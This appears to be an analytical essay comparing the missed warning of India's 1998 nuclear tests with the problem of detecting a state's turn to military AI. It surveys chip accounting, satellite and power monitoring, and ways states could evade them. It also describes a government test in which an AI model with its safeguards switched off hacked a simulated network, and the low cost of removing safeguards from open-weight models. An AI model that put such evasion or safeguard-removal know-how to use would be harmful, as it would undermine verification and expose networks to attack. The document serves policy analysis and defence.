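People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and every review of a missed warning is exposed to it. Jeremiah's ten analysts knew where and on which day India had tested, so they knew which pictures to study and what to look for. The analyst regularly assigned to Pokhran had to pick out the same signs from years of similar activity, without knowing whether there was anything to find.

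Even with these advantages, the ten analysts found only material that might have suggested that "something might be going on", in Jeremiah's words. If a large team that knew about the test could find nothing stronger, the lone analyst, who did not know, could hardly have been expected to predict it.

Investigators who look back from a known event will usually find something suspicious. Suppose a team looks for twenty kinds of oddity at a test site, from an extra truck to a new fence, and each appears by chance in one ordinary month out of ten. If the oddities are independent, the team will find at least one of them in 88 percent of ordinary months, and three or more in 32 percent. Three oddities in the month before a test may therefore be chance, even if they look like missed warnings afterward.

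Reviewers could allow for this by giving analysts several batches of old pictures with the dates removed and asking which one came from just before a test. If the analysts did no better than chance, the pictures did not contain a usable warning. Jeremiah had ten days for his review, which left little time for such an experiment.

Shryock had little patience with complaints about hindsight, because a post-mortem has to come afterwards, but he gives a sensible rule for using it fairly. When his office reviewed the 1974 coup in Cyprus, it criticised analysts for implying in early July that no coup was likely soon, after they had warned of one in June. It did not blame them for failing to predict the date. By the same rule, it is fair to ask why the CIA analysts' paper of 13 April 1998 gave readers no reason to worry about a test, but not to blame the analysts for failing to predict that it would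 happen on 11 May.

Some failures, such as leaving the satellite film of the early 1970s unexamined or not watching Pokhran more closely once the BJP took office, would have been mistakes even if India had never tested. Reviewers can criticise mistakes like these with more confidence than they can claim that somebody should have recognised a particular truck.

Who conducts a review can also affect its findings. Shryock thought policymakers used reviews to blame intelligence for failed policies, and agencies reviewing themselves tended to deny that anything had gone wrong. Four reviews followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two of them internal to the CIA. Holland's *The Politics of Postmortems* found that they drew very different conclusions from the same facts.

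### A "colossal" failure, or half of one

Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the missed warning "colossal". In the committee's statement *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998), he explained that the agencies had missed an event that led to a new nuclear arms race in South Asia. Jeremiah thought the failure was serious but pointed out that nobody had died. He told a reporter that it was "about equal" parts American failure and Indian success.

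Shelby was judging how important the event was, while Jeremiah was separating its causes. They also disagreed about the agencies' conduct. Shelby said that the secret report described a "disturbing pattern of complacency and poor performance", though he did not present the phrase as a quotation and it may be his own summary. Jeremiah told reporters that "complacency" was unfair. But Shelby also quoted him as calling the shortfalls "chronic", which is harsher than anything Jeremiah said to the press. Each man had a reason to be partial. Jeremiah was speaking as the guest of the agency that had commissioned him, and Shelby's committee had been complaining about weak coordination for years.

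Jeremiah's even split should not be taken as a measurement, because India's secrecy and the shortage of American attention worked together, and a large enough change in either might have produced a warning. Clark gives more weight to the Indian side, but India exploited the American agencies' reliance on satellite pictures, which was their own weakness. The agencies could do nothing about India's skill at hiding, so a review could help to fix only the American half.

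### What a warning would have been worth

Shelby's charge is weaker if India would have tested anyway. Jeremiah thought it would have, although this was only his personal opinion and a convenient one for the agencies. The history supports him. The 1995 protest reached a prime minister who was already reluctant to test, whereas Vajpayee had wanted to test since 1996 and already knew sanctions would follow. A warning in mid-April 1998 would have let Richardson confront Vajpayee in person, and might have won a delay.

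A warning that April could also have helped the United States prepare for Pakistan's response. American officials had 17 days between India's first explosions and Pakistan's tests on 28 May to persuade Nawaz Sharif not to follow. If an agent had immediately reported Vajpayee's order of 8 or 9 April, they would have had about seven weeks, most of them before Pakistani crowds and politicians began demanding a response. They could have used the time to work out what protection or aid to offer. Sharif might have tested anyway, but an early warning had a better chance of changing his decision than any other.

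Officials could have made some of these preparations without a warning. Davis quotes a 1996 working group on intelligence reform, which argued that after a surprise, governments should ask whether they "were at an appropriate level of readiness". Everyone in Washington who followed the subject knew that India could test and that Pakistan would then be under pressure to do the same. A few officials could have drafted a plan for that case in a few weeks, which would have been worth the effort even if they put the chance of an Indian test that year at only 5 or 10 percent. By the working group's standard, the officials who never drafted one share the blame with the analysts who gave no warning.

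## What a turn from civilian to military AI would consist of

India's 1998 nuclear tests made its turn to weapons unmistakable. A turn from civilian to military AI has no equivalent event, so a government that fears one in another country must first decide what would count as a turn. The United States and China, which have the strongest civilian AI industries, both openly buy AI for their armed forces, so they are not hedging on military AI as a whole. They may still be holding back from particular uses, such as weapons that choose targets without human approval, and they could drop that restraint quickly.

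### Four kinds of turn

A state could turn to military AI by making a political decision, moving civilian computers or staff to military work, adapting an existing model, or deploying a model in weapons, command systems or cyber operations. Like the nuclear thresholds, these steps may come years apart, and a state can skip some of them. For example, an army that adapts a downloaded model does not need to take over anyone's computers.

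China's leaders publicly decided long ago to use civilian technology for military purposes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates the current policy to 2007. One of its aims is to let civilian firms compete for defence contracts. Xi Jinping has since urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to adopt AI faster. A secret decision would therefore have to concern something narrower, such as ordering the leading AI companies to put military work ahead of their customers. Only a handful of people might know of it, as with Vajpayee's order to test.

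Diverting computing power to military AI resembles taking plutonium from a civilian reactor. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in data centres, and an operator can switch the chips from civilian to military work by loading different software, then switch them back the next day. Moving staff is harder to hide. In 1973, John Pinajian found that people were missing from the laboratories at Trombay. But a company's engineers can do military work under contract at their usual workplace.

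Evidence of such links can be hard to interpret. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to the report, people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed, and the visits might have been for something as routine as a sales demonstration.

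Adapting a model means changing an existing one to suit a new job. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the numbers the models learned in training, so anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and train them further. Another method, distillation, trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese military researchers had done this with answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) adds that Reuters had reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and that distilled models can run locally without vast computing resources. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but they do not show that any equipment is in service.

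Deployment gives soldiers access to a model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) lists the American Maven Smart System among the AI systems that help commanders make decisions. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran. Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, reportedly ran within Maven at the time. In June The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school. A supplier may therefore be unable to tell outsiders how an army is using its model, even if it is willing to.

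The table sets each turn beside its nearest nuclear counterpart.

| Turn in AI | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Decision to build a weapon | The general decision is already public, so a secret one would concern scale or a particular use |
| Transfer of computers or staff | Diversion of plutonium from a civilian reactor | The operator can switch the same chips back and forth |
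| Adaptation of a model | Turning a test device into a usable weapon | The work may take days and needs no special site |
| Deployment | Giving the armed forces weapons, drills and a chain of command | Armies often do it gradually and in public |

Military AI has no close equivalent to a nuclear test or a declaration of nuclear status. An army can test a model on its own computers without producing a seismic signal. An army that already advertises for AI suppliers also has no obvious moment to declare that it has turned to military AI.

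The closest equivalent to a test explosion may be a published experiment by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

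AISI's experiment is strong evidence that a commercial product can do work that a military cyber unit would want done, though it does not show that a user of the public version could break into a defended company. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience. No government had to choose to create the ability that the experiment demonstrated, unlike the device India exploded in 1974, which its government had chosen to build.

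### What carries over from the nuclear cases

One reason to compare military AI with nuclear hedging is that a state's abilities are easier to observe than its intentions. Analysts could count India's reactors but could not observe Indira Gandhi's decisions. Similarly, outsiders can test a published model and estimate what an army could do with it, but they know little about the army's orders. A state with strong AI companies has something like nuclear latency, whether or not it plans to use that potential for military purposes.

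Intelligence agencies could also neglect available evidence again. Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others concerned finding American ships and submarines, choosing targets, and making and detecting faked videos. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests and then read a large subset themselves. Like the satellite film that went unexamined in the early 1970s, the requests would have been useless for warning if no one had analyzed them.

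These requests are no longer online. Their disappearance could be a sign of new secrecy, like the gap in India's plutonium statistics that worried Canada. But Probasco and colleagues give no reason for it, and websites also routinely remove old notices.

Both fields also have a scarce physical ingredient. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should track AI chips because all AI development depends on them and few companies can supply them. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. A government that could count another country's chips could estimate the largest model that country could train, much as it could use the size of a plutonium stock to estimate how many bombs the country could build.

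### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why governments have managed to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. They rate two features of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses require the same development work, whether armies deploy it in recognisable ways, and how fast someone can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology.

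Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1963 American estimate that found the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Civilian and military uses of AI are at least as hard to distinguish. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development work with Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to answer its customers. The two technologies therefore share this difficulty, although critics of the comparison often cite it as a difference.

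Nuclear technology and AI differ much more in their integration with the rest of the economy and the military. Nuclear plants have few uses and usually stand apart from other industry, so an inspector with full access to one learns little about the country's army or banks. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider security concerns. An inspector with full access to an AI data centre might see a bank's records, a company's trade secrets and the army's supply plans.

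Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall into a "dead zone", along with drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites. Outsiders would need close access to tell civilian from military uses, and governments would refuse it because inspectors would learn too much. Treaties have almost always failed in this zone. They suggest that governments should try to limit what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping for a warning.

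Their forecast for AI rests on less evidence than their account of nuclear technology, because it extends the theory to a technology that was not among their 24 cases. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and much military AI is of this kind.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to distinguish Soviet space rockets from long-range missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the two were easy to tell apart. Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in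 a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Military AI would become easier to recognise if armies came to rely on their own models and machines. For now, China's purchases suggest the opposite, since the PLA has been asking for commercial models by name.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about inspection in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They think states could eventually check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including limits on military use, without exposing secret models and data. Monitoring devices would confirm that a data centre was following the rules and reveal little else. If this worked, it would address the worry about disclosure, but many of the devices have yet to be built or fully tested. Monitoring would also require the consent of the government being monitored, which India never gave at Pokhran.

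### Where the comparison breaks down

Each new bomb needs more plutonium, whereas an AI model needs many chips during training but far fewer afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Suppose adapting a model costs $3,000 and a high-end chip rents for $2.50 an hour. That buys 1,200 chip-hours, or a little over six days on eight chips. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use about 2.9 million chip-hours, 2,400 times as many. Counting chips may therefore help identify who can build a leading model, but not who has adapted one.

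Copying adds a further difficulty because the state that adapts a model may not be the one that built it. The committees contrast AI with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. American carriers could find and remove Huawei's radios, at great expense, but anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The tool's origin is weak evidence of who used it, whereas a nuclear explosion under Rajasthan could only have been India's.

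Private companies own most of the leading models, whereas the Indian government owned the plutonium plant at Trombay. Some companies define and announce their own capability thresholds. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. While its Astra model was still unreleased, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. No nuclear laboratory of the 1970s published such notices. They make it easier for foreign analysts to judge a model's abilities, but don't help them predict what a government will do with those abilities.

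The mix of suppliers also makes civilian and military work harder to tell apart. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties made up 11 of the 15 most frequent winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Many of them probably have informal ties to the state, but it is still ordinary for a civilian company in China to take on military work.

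A state that turns civilian AI to military use is usually acting lawfully. A secret nuclear weapons programme in an NPT member gives other governments grounds for protest or sanctions, but no comparable treaty forbids military AI. A government that detected the turn early might have no violation to cite, and the warning would be worth less if it led to no useful action.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for understanding how analysts go wrong than for knowing what to look for. Analysts watching for a turn to military AI may again neglect public evidence, misjudge a foreign leader or trust the assurances of people who have not been told the plan. But they will not find a test shaft, and they cannot assume that a small, quiet site is harmless.

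### What "sudden" means when military use is routine

Chinese military buying of AI has been visible for years. In 2021 CSET, the Georgetown centre, published a study of nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020. The 9,000 requests of 2023 and 2024 average about 375 a month, or 12 a day. An analyst who raised the alarm at each new request would be worse off than those who watched Pokhran, because the Pokhran site had quiet months.

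Recent notices are more specific about models, as IANS's summary of the House report shows:

| Date of notice | What the PLA sought |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, open to local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system, for development with Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Four Chinese model families that could write software and run AI agents on a network cut off from the internet |
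| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" |

The request for the training range is the most worrying, but armies also practise attacks to defend against them. A notice shows what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. It would be hard to choose a single date from this list, or from the years before it, on which China turned to military AI.

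A change of pace would be easier to identify. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 contract awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. At that rate the number would double in a little under four years, so a doubling within six months would be a clear break. The figures cover only published contracts, most of them small, and the 2,090 with a stated value averaged about $256,000. A government could hide a surge by awarding contracts in secret, and the published number might then fall.

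Suddenness also depends on how long other governments need to respond. The PLA's requests for AI often set a deadline of three to six months, coincidentally the time Levite and Dalton's threshold state would need to build a device. Those deadlines are for small, experimental projects. Equipping a whole army would take longer, but loading a newer model onto machines the army already owns could take much less time.

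The last possibility has no nuclear precedent. India's ability to make plutonium grew over years of visible construction, but an army's ability to attack computer networks could jump in the week a company releases a model, without any new decision by its government. If the PLA installed the GLM models it asked for in 2024, it could replace them whenever Zhipu published a better version. The House committees cite an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. AISI found that open-weight models had trailed the best ones by six to ten months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed, although it warned that the trend might not hold for the newest systems.

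A warning about military AI therefore needs to name a use, a scale and a period. "China is militarising its AI" has been true for years and can't be proved wrong. Forecasts that could be proved wrong include "Within three months the government will move a tenth of its largest AI companies' computing to military work" and "The army will let AI agents attack foreign networks without a human approving each target". Analysts who leave "sudden" and "military" undefined would produce more of the untestable judgments that Miller had to leave out.

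## Watching for a military turn in AI: the available signs and a worked case

Once analysts have named the use, scale and date of the military turn they fear, they can start looking for signs of it. Most published methods come from people designing treaties to limit AI, and mainly address whether a government has undeclared chips. But a government with a large civilian AI industry could give its army time on computers that foreigners already know about, so it would not need hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between inspectors finding undeclared computers and finding undeclared uses of declared ones. Physical signs are much better suited to finding undeclared computers.

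### Counting chips

Chip accounting means tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect it to work better than searching for secret sites, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. The supply chain is also narrow. Three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

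Koopmanschap and Barten also use data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how many existing chips a government could be hiding. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

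That million is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists. Resale, small buyers and poor records would produce the same gap. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the missing chips are probably scattered. A government that wanted to hide more could smuggle chips or buy them through front companies.

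Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or what it is doing. The buildings Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips, because it looked for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". AI companies often rent computers from larger cloud companies, and an army could do the same.

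### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites can pick out a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, but the equipment that smaller sites need is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could photograph | Similar ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
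| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Few of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | A large share of commercial buildings |

The main test Koopmanschap and Barten cite is of Joshua Clymer's automatic image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those data centres were not deliberately hidden. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

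The usual innocent explanation for an unknown site is that it is a commercial data centre whose owner has not publicised it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one independent check among several. Images also give only a rough idea of a site's size. TechSpot reports that estimates based on cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans are running.

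A government could also put its chips under the sea. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company now operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a rich state could train a leading model this way with 100,000 H100-equivalents if it accepted high costs and long delays.

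The main obstacle is repairs, because technicians have to unplug, clean and replace parts by hand. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

An underwater site would be hard to find once it was running. At a depth of 35 metres, its heat would be indistinguishable from natural variation in surface temperature, except in the calmest water. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Even then, the hum of the site's transformers resembles that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

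Building the site would be more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. But a government could lay the cables years before anyone was looking. Teague and colleagues think a government would be more likely to disguise a data centre as a factory or put it in a mine, where technicians could reach it easily.

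### Measuring electricity

AI data centres run day and night, while most businesses use less power after closing time. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that even 16 H100 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts with their cooling, as much as 20 American households. Power companies already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power on its supply lines with its customers' meter readings and cut theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80 percent.

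Chips are harder to find at sites that already use a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that someone could perform 10²⁶ training operations within two years by hiding 16 chips at each of about 130 sites. The United States briefly required developers to report models that used more computing than this. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips, but inspectors who visited about 2,650 of them at random each year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years.

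These figures apply to a government searching its own territory, with meters it trusts and a right to enter buildings. A foreign intelligence service would usually have neither. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. Steady demand can also come from innocent customers such as cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines, averaging about 75 megawatts each.

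Researchers have also tried to use electricity consumption to work out what known computers are doing. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses more power, and exchanging results, which uses less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre with this rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide.

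The method detected 87 percent of runs within a day, even under the best disguise the researchers found. In a small trial, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result. But ordinary bulk jobs can produce a similar rhythm in power use, and batteries could smooth it out.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method on a real H200 chip, recording the current it drew during its declared work and then looking for departures from that recording. The method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the operator ran training during the original recording, the method could later miss hidden training with no sign that it was failing. Analysts had a similar problem at Pokhran, where years of army activity had made trucks look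 ordinary.

Power readings are worse at showing how much computing has been done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, hid extra work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity while keeping its energy use no higher than honest work could require. Under strict conditions, some of which nobody can yet enforce, they could lower the limit on hidden work to 5.9 percent. They measured single chips, and the limit for a whole data centre is still unknown.

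Installing any of these meters would also require the owner's consent, or at least access to the site. The meters might show that a chip was training a model, but not whether the model was for a bank or an army, because similar training runs would draw much the same power whoever had ordered them.

### Documents, staff and conversations

An order to redirect civilian computers is more likely to leave traces in what people write and say. Researchers have not measured how reliable these signs are for AI, so the table's entries are inferences from the nuclear cases and from how companies ordinarily behave.

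| Sign | What it could reveal | Innocent cause | How concealment weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What the army wants and which models it prefers | Routine modernisation | The army buys secretly or through a contractor |
| Movements of staff | Engineers leaving civilian projects | Resignations, mergers, better offers elsewhere | Engineers do military work at their usual desks |
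| Silence in publications | Research that has become secret | Commercial secrecy or a finished project | Researchers keep publishing on harmless subjects |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, schedules and new contacts | Ordinary talks between an army and a supplier | Officials meet in person |
| Human sources and whistleblowers | The decision and its purpose | Rumours, grudges, misunderstandings | Managers tell few people and give the rest a cover story |

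Procurement notices are the easiest of these to collect. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on an online forum, mentions a tool for estimating Ukraine's computing capacity from its public procurement website. Analysts should save notices as they appear, since governments can take them down, as happened with the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues collected. Analysts also need a count of notices from ordinary months for comparison.

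Intercepted messages might reveal an order, but data traffic reveals little about the work itself. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. An operator can make the traffic that does leave look like ordinary business traffic, or disconnect the training computers from outside networks.

Information about why a project has changed is most likely to come from someone inside the company or government. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but think their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of telling a foreign government in any month, independently of the others. A secret shared by 50 people has about a 40 percent chance of leaking that month, while one shared by five has about a 5 percent chance.

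### How much computing a capable model needs

A count of chips is useful for warning only if it helps analysts estimate what a country's AI can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a large stock of chips remains a good reason to watch a country.

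Under Parshall's assumptions about chip speed, such a model might need few chips. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would do about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 146 days, while half a million chips would take about three days. An analyst who knows only that a country has half a million chips therefore knows that it could train such a model, but not whether it has the algorithms to make a good one.

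Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes chip counts even less informative, because developers benefit from the computing behind the stronger model without needing the chips themselves. In November 2026 Reuters reported that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, analysts who judged a country's models only by its chips could underestimate them. A search for hidden data centres would probably have missed the distillation that Reuters found in Chinese military papers and patents.

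### A month of ambiguous signs

Imagine a country with 500,000 declared H100-equivalents, most of them in the data centres of a few private companies. A party that promised to put the country's best AI to military use has just won an election. During its first month in office, foreign analysts notice the following:

- Satellite pictures show new cooling equipment at a disused factory, enough for an estimated 7 megawatts.
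- The country's largest AI company postpones a new product.
- Its customers complain that its existing service has become slow.
- Thirty of its researchers withdraw from a conference.
- The army's procurement website goes offline.
- A deputy defence minister tells a foreign diplomat that nothing has changed.

The government may be building a hidden site, redirecting 2 percent of its declared computing power, adapting an existing model, or doing none of these.

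| | Hidden site | Redirecting 2 percent | Adapting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 10,000, away from the known data centres | 10,000, in the known data centres | Eight, for about six days |
| Time before work can start | Months or years | Perhaps a day | Perhaps a day |
| Most useful signs | Missing chips, unexplained cooling equipment | People who know of the order, customers who lose computing time | Papers, purchases, heavy use of a foreign model |
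| What researchers have tested on AI | Finding unconcealed sites above 10 megawatts in satellite pictures | Telling training from other work, on one chip and in simulation | No method of early detection |

The steps below are inferences, except for the tests in the last row. The lessons come from two nuclear surprises, and nobody has tested whether they improve warnings about AI.

The first lesson, from 1998, applies before any of the month's signs appear. Like the BJP, the new government could keep its promise quickly, since redirecting 10,000 chips might take only a contract or a phone call. The election alone therefore justifies assigning more people to the country and recording what a normal month looks like.

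The factory is the most striking sign but may be the least relevant. Its owner probably ordered the cooling equipment before the election, so the equipment is weak evidence of a new decision. That does not rule out a military use, since India's shafts were also years old when Vajpayee decided to use them. If the estimate of 7 megawatts is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the site could hold from 3,500 to 14,000 H100-equivalents. It could also be a cold store. The lesson of 1974 is that interpreters should examine any older pictures of the factory on file.

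Inspectors could test for a hidden site more directly if the country let them in. Moving 10,000 chips to the factory would leave 2 percent of the declared stock missing. If inspectors checked 150 serial numbers at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. The check would not work if the government had filled the factory with undeclared, smuggled chips.

If the government is redirecting chips instead, the same inspectors will find every chip in its place, satellites will photograph the same buildings, and the power company will record about the same demand. Even the most optimistic limit from the experiments on single chips, 5.9 percent, is almost three times the 2 percent analysts are looking for.

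In a month, the redirected chips could do about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations. Many recent Claude models may have needed up to five times as many. The chips could also start running an existing model for the army on the first day.

The slow service, the postponed product and the missing researchers could all result from redirection, but also from a failed training run that forced the company to start again. The best evidence of redirection would come from people who had lost computing time or knew why others had. Analysts could ask the company's large customers what it had told them, and collectors could try to reach the engineers who allocate computing time. If about 50 people know of the order, a leak is much more likely than it was in India, where far fewer people knew.

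The deputy minister's denial should hardly affect the estimate, for the same reasons as the Indian assurances of April 1998. Analysts would learn more by finding out whether the deputy minister would know about such an order.

Adapting a model would probably leave no physical sign. In the earlier example, it took 1,200 chip-hours, which the country's declared chips could supply in less than nine seconds. The missing procurement notices might be a clue, although a broken website is at least as likely an explanation.

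If army researchers were distilling a foreign company's model, the company might notice many systematic questions, but legitimate customers also send questions in bulk. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Governments that fear such uses should assume that the country can already adapt a model, and prepare without waiting for a warning.

Analysts still have to combine the signs into one estimate. Suppose they are judging whether the government redirected at least 2 percent of declared capacity to military work this month, and they already put the chance at 5 percent because of the election. They think the trouble at the AI company is four times as likely if the government redirected that capacity than if it didn't, and the missing website twice as likely. Using the method applied earlier to Pokhran, they would raise their estimate to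 about 30 percent.

But if they count the slow service, the late product and the missing researchers as three independent signs, each four times as likely with redirection as without it, they will reach 87 percent. One failed training run could explain all three, so 30 percent is the better estimate. Normal-looking pictures of the known data centres should not lower that estimate, because redirection would not change how the centres look.

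A 30 percent chance is high enough to justify a closer look, but not sanctions. Baker and colleagues suggest answering ambiguous signs in steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. These steps assume a treaty, and without one a foreign government could insist only on asking for clarification. It could ask about the use of civilian computing in general, without mentioning the researchers or the factory, so that it would not reveal its indicators the way Washington did in 1995.

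The analysts should tell officials exactly what the 30 percent refers to, and name the person who will check the signs again in two weeks. Without such a person, attention could lapse, as it did with India's programme after the American estimate of August 1972.
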